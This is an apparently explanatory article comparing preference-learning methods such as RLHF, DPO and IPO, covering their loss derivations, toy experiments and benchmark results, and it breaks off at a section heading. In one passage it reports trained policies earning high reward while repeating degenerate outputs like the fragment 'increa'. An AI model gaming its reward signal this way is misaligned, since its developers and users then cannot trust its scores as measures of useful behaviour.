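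log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β

The condition requires that the reference model not favour the dispreferred answer so strongly that RLHF's best policy still favours it after training. The example with A and B breaks it because the left side, log(0.2/0.8) or −1.39, is less than the right side, −0.85. The best policy therefore still wrote B 63% of the time. With β at 0.5, the right side would be −1.70, so the condition would hold and the best policy would write A 58% of the time.

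When the condition fails, according to the paper, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty in RLHF still favours the dispreferred answer. DPO instead keeps increasing the preferred answer's advantage relative to the reference model. Its loss can fall and its gradient shrink before the policy favours the preferred answer.

The description of RLHF's optimum is correct, but the theorem's proof has a gap because it includes only one label for each pair, A over B. With only that label, raising A's probability always lowers the DPO loss, so the loss never reaches a minimum, whether or not the condition holds. Once the data includes labels from the 30% of judges who would pick B under the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 0.85, which gives A a probability of 37%, the same as RLHF. The paper's appendix also gives the same formula for DPO's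 optimum as for RLHF's. So the condition seems to identify pairs on which both methods would leave the dispreferred answer more likely, not where the methods differ.

The paper's measurements are still useful. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1, 45.5% of pairs in a common preference dataset broke the condition. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference model's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of that spread probably comes from length, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so a good long answer can be less probable than a bad short one. A broken condition is therefore weak evidence that the reference model is bad at distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

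In another experiment, the researchers deliberately damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers with a baseline's, DPO won 15% to 17% of the time after a correction for length. A variant with an added margin, which keeps the gradient strong on pairs that the reference model gets wrong, won 24% to 28%. DPO evidently has trouble recovering from a bad starting point. The experiment didn't include an RLHF run, so it can't show whether RLHF would have recovered better.

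*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different problem with the reference model. It proves, under mild assumptions, that a DPO-style loss cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference model was already ideal. If 70% of judges prefer A and the reference model already writes A 70% of the time, one might want training to leave that rate unchanged. But moving the policy further toward A lowers the DPO loss, and with β at 1 the optimal policy writes A 85% of the time. The proof also covers IPO. RLHF has the same problem, because the 85% comes from the objective it shares with DPO, which treats the reference model as a starting point to improve on everywhere.

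### When one of the models is too weak

If the networks can't represent the optimal solution, RLHF and DPO can produce different policies even with unlimited data. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out which method does better in each case, scoring a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | The reward model can express the true reward | The reward model cannot |
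|---|---|---|
| The policy can express the optimum | The two are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| The policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When only the policy is too weak, RLHF recovers the true reward and then looks for the best policy the model can represent. DPO looks for the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the labels, but if no policy predicts them perfectly, that policy may not get the highest reward. Generating fresh pairs during training doesn't solve this problem, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO closer to RLHF's objective. When only the reward model is too weak, its errors carry over to the policy under RLHF but not under DPO. If both are too weak in exactly the same way, RLHF and ordinary DPO perform equally well, but DPO with fresh pairs can outperform both.

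Shi and colleagues think the policy is more often the weak part, because its task is harder. A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy chooses one token at a time, and to be optimal, each choice must reflect how well the answers that could follow are likely to score. Those expected scores depend on both the reward and what the reference model might write next, so they can be complicated even when the reward is simple. This would help explain how OpenAI could train a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

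The same complication can make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues analyse a toy task with two-token answers, described by d features of which only k affect the reward. With n comparisons, the error of DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model fitted to favour a sparse solution can reach about k log d / n. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, the reward model's error would be roughly a third of DPO's, ignoring constants. But the proof of DPO's limit requires n to be at least around d², and the faster rate requires an estimator that is impractical to compute. With that many comparisons, the practical alternative's guaranteed error is no better than DPO's. The theorem therefore shows that a reward model can have an advantage in principle, but not whether ordinary reward models do.

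The paper's experiments, on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 large with safety data, agree with the theory. With an accurate reward and a policy whose lower half was frozen, RLHF beat DPO trained on fresh pairs. With a fully trainable policy and a reward model that could learn only in its top layers, DPO won. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, a separate reward model ranked answers better than DPO's implicit reward, especially when there were fewer pairs.

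Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO won on film reviews in 2023 because the reward model, built from GPT-2 large and trained for only three passes, was weak. That could explain ordinary PPO's results, but it can't explain why PPO also lost when it had the classifier's own score, since that run used no learned reward model.

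## The case for IPO: a bounded objective that keeps the penalty working

The KL penalty is supposed to keep a policy close to the reference model. Azar and colleagues showed that in RLHF and DPO it can fail when every judge prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the data only with an infinite gap between the two answers' rewards, which outweighs any penalty. The best policy therefore never writes B, however large β is. IPO instead rewards an answer according to its chance of winning a comparison. That chance can't exceed one, so a large enough β can always keep the best policy near the reference model.

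### One objective, two ways of scoring

The general objective behind this argument is to maximise

E_(y∼π, y′∼μ) [ Ψ( P(y beats y′) ) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here μ is the source of the answers in the training data, y′ is a competing answer drawn from that source, and Ψ (psi) is any function that never falls as the preference probability rises. The policy gets more reward for answers that are likely to be preferred over competing ones, and Ψ determines how much more.

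One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaged over y′, this is r(y) minus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. This choice therefore leads to the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Azar and colleagues also prove that RLHF and DPO share an optimum when preferences break the Bradley–Terry model, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite.

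IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which gives the method its name. An answer's reward is then its average win rate against answers from the data source. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) describes IPO as the ordinary RLHF objective with a different reward.

The two functions differ most for near-certain wins. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. The first improvement is worth 0.009 under the identity function, and the second is worth 0.41. Azar and colleagues think the log-odds may put too much weight on improvements like the first. Whether it does depends on the application. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine losses out of ten, so a developer worried about rare but serious failures might want a large reward for it.

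An answer's win rate also depends on which answers it is compared with. Suppose almost all the answers in the data are weak, and answer A beats them 99% of the time while answer B beats them 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A would beat B about 84% of the time, yet their IPO rewards differ by only 0.04. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, IPO's best policy would produce A only 1.5 times as often as B.

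### From the objective to a squared loss

Write g(y) for the average win rate of answer y. The previous section's formula for the best policy applies here too, with g as the reward. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another cancels the normalising term, as in DPO. What remains concerns the margin between the two answers,

m(y, y′) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y′) / π_ref(y′) )

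which measures how far training has shifted the odds of y over y′. DPO's implicit reward gap is β times this margin. For IPO's best policy, the margin between any two answers is

m(y, y′) = ( g(y) − g(y′) ) / β

Training could minimise the squared difference between the two sides if g were known, but estimating g directly would require comparing each answer with many others.

Azar and colleagues prove that one label per pair is enough. Let I be 1 if y won its comparison and 0 if it lost. If both answers are drawn independently from the same source, replacing g(y) − g(y′) with I changes the expected loss only by a constant. The margin is one term for y minus a matching term for y′, so averaging over rivals turns the individual labels into win rates. For two equally good answers, I averages one half while the difference in win rates is 0, but the extra half cancels because each pair is equally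 likely to come up in the opposite order, where the margin has the opposite sign.

Each labelled pair can therefore count twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the target for the margin is 1/β. With the loser first, the target is 0. The loss is the average of (m − 1/β)² and m², which is smallest halfway between the two targets. Dropping a constant gives the IPO loss:

loss(π) = E [ ( m(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) )² ]

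The November 2023 version of the paper gives the loss in this form, while the version published in 2024 multiplies it by β. This leaves the minimum in the same place but scales the gradient by β. At the start of training, when the margin is 0, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1/β in the first form and 1 in the second. When β is 0.1, the first gradient is ten times larger, so a learning rate tuned for one form may not suit the other.

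With β at 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5. It pushes a margin of 4 up slightly and a margin of 6 down by the same amount. DPO never pushes a labelled pair's margin back down. At a margin of 5, DPO's implicit reward gap is 0.5 and the pair still has a weight of 0.38, which shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) credits IPO's squared loss with keeping the odds between two answers close to the reference model's, a property that the minimum of DPO's loss lacks.

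### The two-answer example

In the earlier example, a prompt has two possible answers that the reference model writes equally often, and 70% of judges prefer the first. Here β is 0.1.

For RLHF and DPO, dividing the reward gap of 0.85 by β gives a margin of 8.5, and the best policy, as before, writes the first answer about 99.98% of the time. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same result as odds. The judges' odds of 7 to 3, raised to the power 1/β, become about 4,800 to 1.

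IPO compares the first answer with a copy of itself half the time, which counts as a 50% chance of winning, and with the second answer the other half, when it wins 70% of the time. Its average win rate is therefore 60%, and the second answer's is 40%. Dividing the difference of 0.2 by β = 0.1 gives a margin of 2, so the best policy writes the first answer about 88% of the time. The squared loss gives the same margin. Its target is 5 for 70% of the labels and −5 for the other 30%, and the loss is lowest when the margin equals the average target across all labels, which is 2.

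| Judges who prefer the first answer | Margin, RLHF and DPO | How often the policy writes it | Margin, IPO | How often the policy writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 60% | 0.1 | 52% |
| 70% | 8.5 | 99.98% | 2 | 88% |
| 90% | 22 | over 99.99% | 4 | 98% |
| 99% | 46 | over 99.99% | 4.9 | 99.3% |
| 100% | no finite optimum | 100% | 5 | 99.3% |

Azar and colleagues designed IPO for the case in the bottom row, where all judges agree. In that case, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training has no end point, while IPO's loss reaches its minimum at a margin of 5. Raising β to 1 lowers IPO's figure from 99.3% to 62%, and raising β to 10 lowers the figure to 51%, while DPO's optimum stays at 100%.

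The bound doesn't keep a policy's outputs varied if β is very small. With β at 0.01, IPO's margin in the bottom row is 50, and the second answer has a probability close to zero.

The same β sets a different strength of penalty in each method because their rewards are on different scales. To match IPO's 88% in the 70% row, DPO would need a β of about 0.42. The β that DPO needs to match IPO is close to 4 times IPO's when judges are almost evenly split, 5.5 times when 90% agree and more than 9 times when 99% do. An experiment that runs both methods at β = 0.1 therefore constrains the IPO policy much more tightly, and any difference in the results may come from that constraint.

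### Why one label looks like certainty

Most preference datasets appear to show complete agreement among judges because they record only one choice per pair. According to Chen and colleagues, the vast majority in 2024 either used a single rater or released only the majority's choice. If 80% of people would prefer A to B, a dataset with one rater's label for the pair records either a 100% preference for A or, one time in five, a 100% preference for B. Even with three raters, all three would agree 52% of the time.

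Chen and colleagues warn against mistaking one person's choice for a preference that everyone shares, because telling the two apart requires more labels. DPO's loss cannot distinguish between them. Hu, He and Wipf prove that DPO's best policy moves from the reference model towards the single most preferred answer as β falls, but their proof requires preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. They note that a dataset with two answers and one label per prompt, as some public datasets have, may not meet that requirement.

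IPO can't recover the missing information. With β at 0.1, it sets a target margin of 5 for every pair that has a single label, whether the true preference is 51% or 100%. The 88% in the example requires repeated labels for the same pair, or a network that generalises strongly enough across similar pairs to average out their conflicting labels. Real networks do some of this averaging, which also restrains DPO. DPO's infinite margin assumes a policy that can set every answer's probability separately and that trains indefinitely.

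RLHF with a learned reward model has the same infinite gap in theory. Azar and colleagues suggest that it works better in practice because reward models underfit. Developers regularise them or stop training early, so the scores stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO removes the reward model and, with it, this accidental safeguard. Stopping DPO early can replace some of it, but then the number of training steps limits how far the policy moves, and β no longer does so reliably.

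### Experiments with small sets of answers

Azar and colleagues tested their argument on bandit problems with no prompt or language model, where the policy is just a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer. The simplest problem has three answers and three labels: A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. They ran each setting ten times for 18,000 steps, starting from equal probabilities. DPO ended up always choosing A at every β they tried, while IPO kept all three answers in use when β was large. IPO's formula gives A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% when β is 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% when β is 0.1.

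A second experiment tested an answer that never wins. The researchers report that DPO drove its probability to zero at every β, while IPO kept it closer to the reference model's as β rose. They consider this DPO failure less drastic than the first but more common, since a small dataset is bound to contain many answers that appear once and lose. In ordinary preference data with one pair per prompt, this is true of every dispreferred answer.

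However, the dataset printed in the paper for this second experiment doesn't match the reported curves. It contains only two labels, one in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. Neither loss would change C's score on this data, because that score cancels out of the odds between A and B. The curves probably come from a dataset in which C appeared and lost.

The third experiment used four answers with known preference probabilities. The first beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time, so these three form a cycle. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. With β at 0.1, IPO chose the fourth answer and DPO chose the first. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the 99% preference for the first answer over the second.

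That explanation is doubtful. If every pair appears equally often and the reference model is uniform, the scores that minimise DPO's loss rank the answers by their average win rates, as IPO does. The fourth answer wins 69% of the time on average and the first 50%, so DPO's optimum should also favour the fourth. An uneven sample of comparisons, or a run that stopped short of the optimum, could account for the reported choice. When the comparisons are balanced, dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption changes how far the policy moves towards the top answer, but not which answer comes first.

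The largest experiment is the closest to real preference data. It had 1,000 answers that judges liked equally, so the right policy was uniform. It used 1,000 randomly drawn comparisons, so each answer appeared about twice, and by chance some answers only won and others only lost. DPO concentrated probability on a few of the answers that only won and, at low β, pushed some of those that only lost down to a probability of about e⁻⁵⁷, effectively zero. Raising β hardly helped. IPO also failed at low β, but approached the uniform policy as β rose. In a similar test with 100 answers and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods improved with more data, and IPO needed only a fraction of the comparisons that DPO did.

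These last two tests favour IPO by design. The judges have no real preferences and the reference model is already perfect, so the less a method learns from its data, the better it scores. The tests confirm that β controls IPO and barely controls DPO when labels are scarce, but they can't show whether IPO learns as much as DPO when some answers really are better. Azar and colleagues still claim that their minimal experiments prove IPO is better suited to sampled preferences, though they leave language models to future work.

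### A fixed margin leaves the probabilities free

IPO's loss sets a target for the odds between two answers, but not for the probability of either. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 20% and spreads the remaining 60% over other answers. With β at 0.1, the loss is zero whenever the preferred answer is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as the other. A policy could meet this target by giving them 39.7% and 0.27%, or by giving them 1% and 0.007% and putting almost all the rest on answers that no judge has seen. The KL penalty would be much larger for the second policy, but the IPO loss is zero for both.

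Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argue that the KL penalty fails in both DPO and IPO because the labels almost never constrain the policy enough to single out one optimum. Multiplying the probabilities of both answers by the same number leaves either loss unchanged. Their method adds a separate term that trains the policy to keep giving high probability to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning.

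Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimum, the policy that is best under the full objective, but their proof assumes that the data source covers every answer the reference model can write. Their appendix gives an example with three possible answers and data on only two, where infinitely many policies reach the minimum. A typical preference dataset has only two answers per prompt, so IPO, like DPO, leaves the other answers unconstrained. IPO's penalty is therefore guaranteed to keep working only on the probabilities of the compared answers relative to each other.

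Calandriello and colleagues, who include several of IPO's inventors, acknowledge that any method trained on a fixed dataset can reach a low loss while learning to write bad answers that aren't in the dataset. They propose an online version of IPO that trains on pairs of answers sampled from the current policy.

### Pairs that stay in the wrong order

The same loss can also leave the dispreferred answer more likely than the preferred one. When the IPO loss on a pair is zero, the policy's log-odds for the preferred answer equal the reference model's log-odds plus 1/(2β). Chen and colleagues point out that the pair therefore stays misranked if

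log( π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) < −1/(2β)

When β is 0.1, this happens if the reference model makes the dispreferred answer more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one. When β is 1, the threshold falls to 1.65 times.

A factor of 148 is unremarkable for whole answers, since two answers of 100 tokens each can reach it with an average difference of about 5% per token. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct measurements from the previous section, the reference model's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of about 47. If those gaps followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 46% of pairs would lie below −5. To correct a pair with a gap of −47, IPO would need β below about 0.011, which would loosen the constraint on every other pair. Chen and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to give each pair its own margin based on how wrong the reference model is.

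A low loss does guarantee the right order when the reference model's error is smaller. For example, if the reference model's log-odds for a pair are −3 and β is 0.1, the loss starts at 25, and the policy ranks the pair correctly once the loss falls below 4.

It's debatable how much it matters when a model ranks a pair of answers in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues don't recommend measuring a model's quality by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher probability. A penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model must also sometimes outweigh a label, or it would have no effect.

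In principle DPO has the advantage in correcting misranked pairs, because its margin for a pair with a single label has no ceiling, so enough training would correct any misranking. Chen and colleagues found that this seldom happens in practice. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogues for five passes through the data. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Its ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after that, when the model was already overfitting. The experiment had no IPO run, so it doesn't show how many of those pairs IPO would have corrected.

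## Which method scores best when each is tuned

Several studies have compared DPO and IPO, and a few also included PPO or its successors, but no method consistently scores best. IPO matches DPO in some experiments and falls far behind in others. Few of the studies tuned each method separately, so many of the reported gaps may come from the choice of hyperparameters.

### Seventeen algorithms on a small model

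Google's *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, covering 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and continuing Anthropic's dialogues. For each algorithm and task, the researchers tried all 27 combinations of three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of a setting specific to the algorithm. They filtered the runs by reward and ROUGE, then had a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compare the trained policies with the supervised model they started from, on 200 prompts.

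| Method | Wins over the supervised model, summaries | Wins, dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

The researchers name IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms, but their figures support this only for summaries. On dialogues, IPO was about as good as the model it started from. With 200 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the results don't show whether GRPO or DPO is better, but IPO's 18-point deficit on dialogues is too large to be chance.

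This version of DPO was online and collected new preferences as it trained, so its lead over PPO is not evidence about offline training. The meaning of β is also unclear. The researchers tried a β of zero for both DPO and IPO, and it gave the best result in two of three set-ups for each. In the standard losses, a β of zero would leave DPO with no gradient and give IPO an infinite target. The paper describes β as a weight on staying close to the supervised model, so its implementations may differ from the losses in the previous sections.

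### Eight direct methods with more tuning

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues left out RLHF and tuned the direct methods more carefully, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight methods. On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o preferred DPO's summaries to the reference ones 91.2% of the time and IPO's 91.4%. Seven of the eight methods scored between 90% and 93%. All eight did far better than the supervised model, which scored 36%, but the task is so easy that the best method had little room to score higher than the others.

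For a harder test, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 prompts with answers that GPT-4 had scored. They tested the model on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user questions, using a language model to compare each answer with GPT-4's. The model won 19.0% of comparisons after DPO and 19.1% after IPO, up from 2.6% before preference training.

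The difference between pairwise and pointwise losses was clearer. DPO and IPO use pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Pointwise losses raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other's separately. The four pairwise methods had win rates of 19.0% to 21.5% on ArenaHard, compared with 13.5% to 17.3% for the four pointwise methods. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two labelled groups of four, this one gave the largest gap. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity by continuing to push the scores of pairs it already ranks correctly. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the two groups scored much the same.

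The ranking also depended on the benchmark. With Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 24.5%. On ArenaHard, its win rate was 15.9%, compared with 22.3% for SimPO, a direct method that uses no reference model and averages log-probabilities over tokens.

### Twenty variants at their default settings

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, avoided judges by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with one right answer each. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each of 20 methods, DPO and 19 variants that included IPO. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training problems. Li ran each variant at its published default settings, so the results show how the variants perform without tuning.

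DPO averaged 49.8% and IPO 52.4%. After a correction for 19 comparisons, no variant did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains.

The experiment was too small to reliably detect differences of a few points between methods. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points from run to run, so IPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test. Li states that five runs could detect a difference of one point, but a variant called ORPO led by 4.1 points and still failed the test. Li also found that a bug had kept the training data in the same order across runs that were supposed to differ. After fixing it, Li trained DPO and IPO three more times each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and the worst IPO run beat the best DPO run. IPO probably had a small advantage at these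 settings.

The advantage didn't last as the model grew.

| Correct answers on GSM8K | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| SGRPO, online | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run |

SimPO went from last place to first, which Li calls a complete inversion of the ranking. Much of this change comes from formatting, because the figures above count an answer only if it follows the expected format. When a more lenient program extracts the answer, DPO leads at 7 billion parameters with 85.0%, IPO follows with 83.1%, and SimPO drops to 81.0%. DPO overtakes IPO on the largest model under either rule. But the gap between them under the strict rule is 2.5 points, or 33 of 1,319 problems, and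 repeated runs at this size were identical because of the bug, so they don't show how much scores vary between runs.

Online training made a bigger difference than the choice between DPO and IPO. SGRPO, a version of GRPO, beat DPO by 8.9 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model but took about eight times the computing time. It ran without a KL penalty, so the two methods differ in data, loss and penalty, and the comparison can't show which produced the gain. Part of the gap comes from DPO doing badly, since supervised training on correct solutions also beat it by more than 5 points. Two other online variants scored 39.6% and 5.2%, so training on fresh answers doesn't guarantee a good score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, SGRPO and DPO were almost level, at 26.6% and 26.5%.

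### IPO against PPO and GRPO on social bias

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared IPO with two RLHF methods, PPO and GRPO, on reducing social bias, a task with no single right answer. They label the IPO method "DPO" in their results, but they trained it with the IPO loss. They used each method to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, on about 21,000 prompts. For IPO, the training data paired a favourable and an unfavourable answer to each prompt. For PPO and GRPO, Phi-2 generated its own answers and a small reward model scored them for bias. All three methods used the same initial learning rate, and the paper reports no separate tuning.

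GRPO did best on all three bias tests. On BOLD, which prompts a model to write about different groups of people, the average toxicity score fell from 0.029 to 0.014 with GRPO, 0.022 with IPO and 0.027 with PPO. The methods ranked in the same order on RealToxicityPrompts, a test of overt hostility. On BBQ, where the correct response to an ambiguous question is that the answer can't be determined from the text, GRPO was right 31.2% of the time, PPO 30.0% and IPO 28.2%, compared with 27.5% before training. The reward model was trained partly on BBQ sentences, which may have helped PPO and GRPO on that test.

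GRPO beat IPO on all three tests when it sampled four answers per prompt, but did slightly worse on all three when it sampled two. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, IPO and PPO hardly changed its scores. GRPO again lowered toxicity but worsened the model's BBQ score from 48.7% to 47.2%. A learning rate that suited one method or model may have been too low for another.

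### What the 2024 studies found

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* is the most useful of the earlier studies because it varies one factor at a time. It starts from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that averaged 56.8 across 11 benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. The first experiment applied DPO to 14 preference datasets in turn. UltraFeedback raised the average to 61.0, while votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, lowered it to 51.5, mostly because the safety score fell from 92 to 58.

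DPO and PPO were then each trained on five of the datasets. PPO had the higher average score with every dataset, but only by 0.7 points overall. It was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.3 at safety, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. DPO's average varied by 6.3 points across the five datasets, nine times the overall gap between the two methods.

A better reward model also improved PPO's overall results only slightly. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised its score on a test of reward models from 61.0 to 73.6. The PPO policy's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%, but its overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. A team choosing a method in 2024 would have gained more from trying another dataset than from replacing DPO with PPO. The study didn't include IPO.

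Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and IPO in *Insights into Alignment*, and DPO scored higher in two of three setups. They trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, using a β of 0.1 and the same learning rate for every method. GPT-4 scored the results out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. After supervised fine-tuning, DPO scored 6.75 and IPO 6.18. Without supervised fine-tuning, both did much worse, with DPO at 4.92 and IPO at 3.11. When the researchers started from a version of Mistral that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, IPO scored slightly higher than DPO, 7.60 to 7.51.

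### Why IPO's rank varies

Some of this variation comes from β, since the same value constrains IPO much more tightly than DPO. This fits the results of Saeidi and colleagues, where IPO did worst when the model still had to learn to hold a conversation, and best when it already could and had little left to learn. DPO's looser constraint can also do harm, which may be why IPO did better than DPO on Li's smaller models. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β separately for each method, DPO and IPO scored almost the same.

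The results also depend on which values of β are tried. Spangher and colleagues tried 0, 0.1 and 0.5 for DPO but 0, 0.5 and 1 for IPO. If β has its usual meaning in their code, then at 0.5 IPO trains the model to make the preferred answer's probability, relative to the other answer's, only 2.7 times what it was under the reference model. For whole answers that is almost no change. IPO may therefore have done poorly on dialogues because the useful values were never tried.

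The other cause is how the code computes the margin in IPO's loss, which compares the log-probabilities of two answers. A program can either sum the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens or average them. IPO's derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, which means summing. When the log-probabilities are summed and β is 0.1, two 100-token answers reach the target margin of 5 once each token of the preferred answer is about 2.5% more likely and each token of the other is about 2.5% less likely.

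If the program averages instead, the target of 5 applies per token, so the total margin for the same two answers becomes 500. Raising the preferred answer's probability can contribute little, since a token that already has a probability of 50% can at most double. Nearly all of the shift would have to come from making every token of the dispreferred answer dozens of times less likely. In practice the policy never reaches the target, and the loss keeps pushing the margin wider throughout training, much as DPO's does. To restore the original target for 100-token answers, a developer would have to raise β from 0.1 to 10.

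Hugging Face's training library, TRL, originally summed the log-probabilities for IPO. In January 2024, after consulting IPO's inventors, Hugging Face called this an error and switched to averaging. This improved IPO's results to about the level of DPO's in its tests, but took the loss further from its derivation. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that a length-normalised quantity is no longer strictly a probability. With averaging, the permitted change also grows with the length of the answers, so the same β constrains a long answer far less than a short one.

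An IPO result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both β and the version of the loss. Saeidi and colleagues used TRL a few months after the change but don't give the version. The older code would have kept the IPO model very close to the reference model, which could explain why it trailed, but that explanation doesn't hold if they used the newer code.

### What the scores can and cannot show

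A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers a model's answer to its opponent's, so it depends on the opponent. DPO won 91% of the time against Reddit users' summaries but 19% of the time against GPT-4 on ArenaHard. A narrow win counts as much as an overwhelming one. Two methods with equal win rates against a third model may not be equally good. DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline both beat the supervised Gemma model 69% of the time, but one could still clearly beat the other in a direct comparison.

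Judges also make mistakes. Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at 70%. If its errors were random, a policy that was better on every prompt would win only 70% of the time, and a true win rate of 70% would be measured as 58%. GRPO won 75% of the time on summaries, which is above the 70% maximum. The excess could be due to chance or to a bias that the judge shared with the reward model, since both were Gemma models. Testing on more prompts would reduce the effect of chance but would not remove a shared bias.

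Learned scorers, such as reward models and toxicity classifiers, measure only what they have learned to recognise. Some of Spangher and colleagues' policies earned high rewards while repeating identical outputs, and their examples of bad behaviour include a summary that just repeats the fragment "increa". Toxicity scores don't measure whether a reply is relevant. When Reddy and colleagues gave their GRPO model a post claiming there was a jihadist in the White House, it replied that it had a friend who used to be in the U.S. Army. They count this harmless reply as a success because the model didn't go along with the premise, although the reply has nothing to do with the post.

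Checking answers by program removes the judge, but the score can still depend heavily on the format rule. Before any further training, Li's 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.7% on GSM8K under the strict rule and 62.9% under the lenient one.

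## Whether the data source matters more than the loss

Ordinary RLHF differs from ordinary DPO and IPO in its data as well as its loss. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* had already found that switching datasets changed DPO's average score much more than switching to PPO did, suggesting that the data deserved more attention. In 2024, several teams separated the two effects by running the same loss on fixed pairs and on answers the policy had just written. Fresh answers usually gave better results, often by a wide margin, but a weak judge could cancel the advantage.

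### Who writes, who judges, and when

Developers choose who or what writes the two answers in a preference pair, who or what judges them, and whether each step happens before or during training. They can combine these choices in many ways.

| Training | Who writes the answers | Who judges them | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on Anthropic's dialogues | Other models | People | Before training |
| DPO in Li's mathematics experiments | The model before DPO | A program | Before training |
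| The PPO stage of InstructGPT | The current policy | A reward model | During training |
| DPO with online AI feedback | The current policy | A second language model | During training |
| Training in rounds | The policy from the previous round | People or a model | Between rounds |

The DPO and IPO losses need only a prompt and two labelled answers, so either can train offline or online. In online DPO, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a batch, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the policy takes one step on those pairs before it writes more. The step changes the probabilities of the answers but does not account for how that change will affect later samples.

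*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a fixed dataset soon stops being on-policy even if the reference model wrote it, because the policy moves away from the reference model during training. If another model wrote the data, it is off-policy from the start. GPT-2 Large, for example, gave much lower probability to answers by Google's PaLM 2-S than to its own. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, as Rafailov and colleagues did, reduces the initial mismatch but not the later drift. RLHF has a similar mismatch when its reward model learns from a fixed set of pairs and then stays frozen.

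### One loss on fixed and fresh pairs

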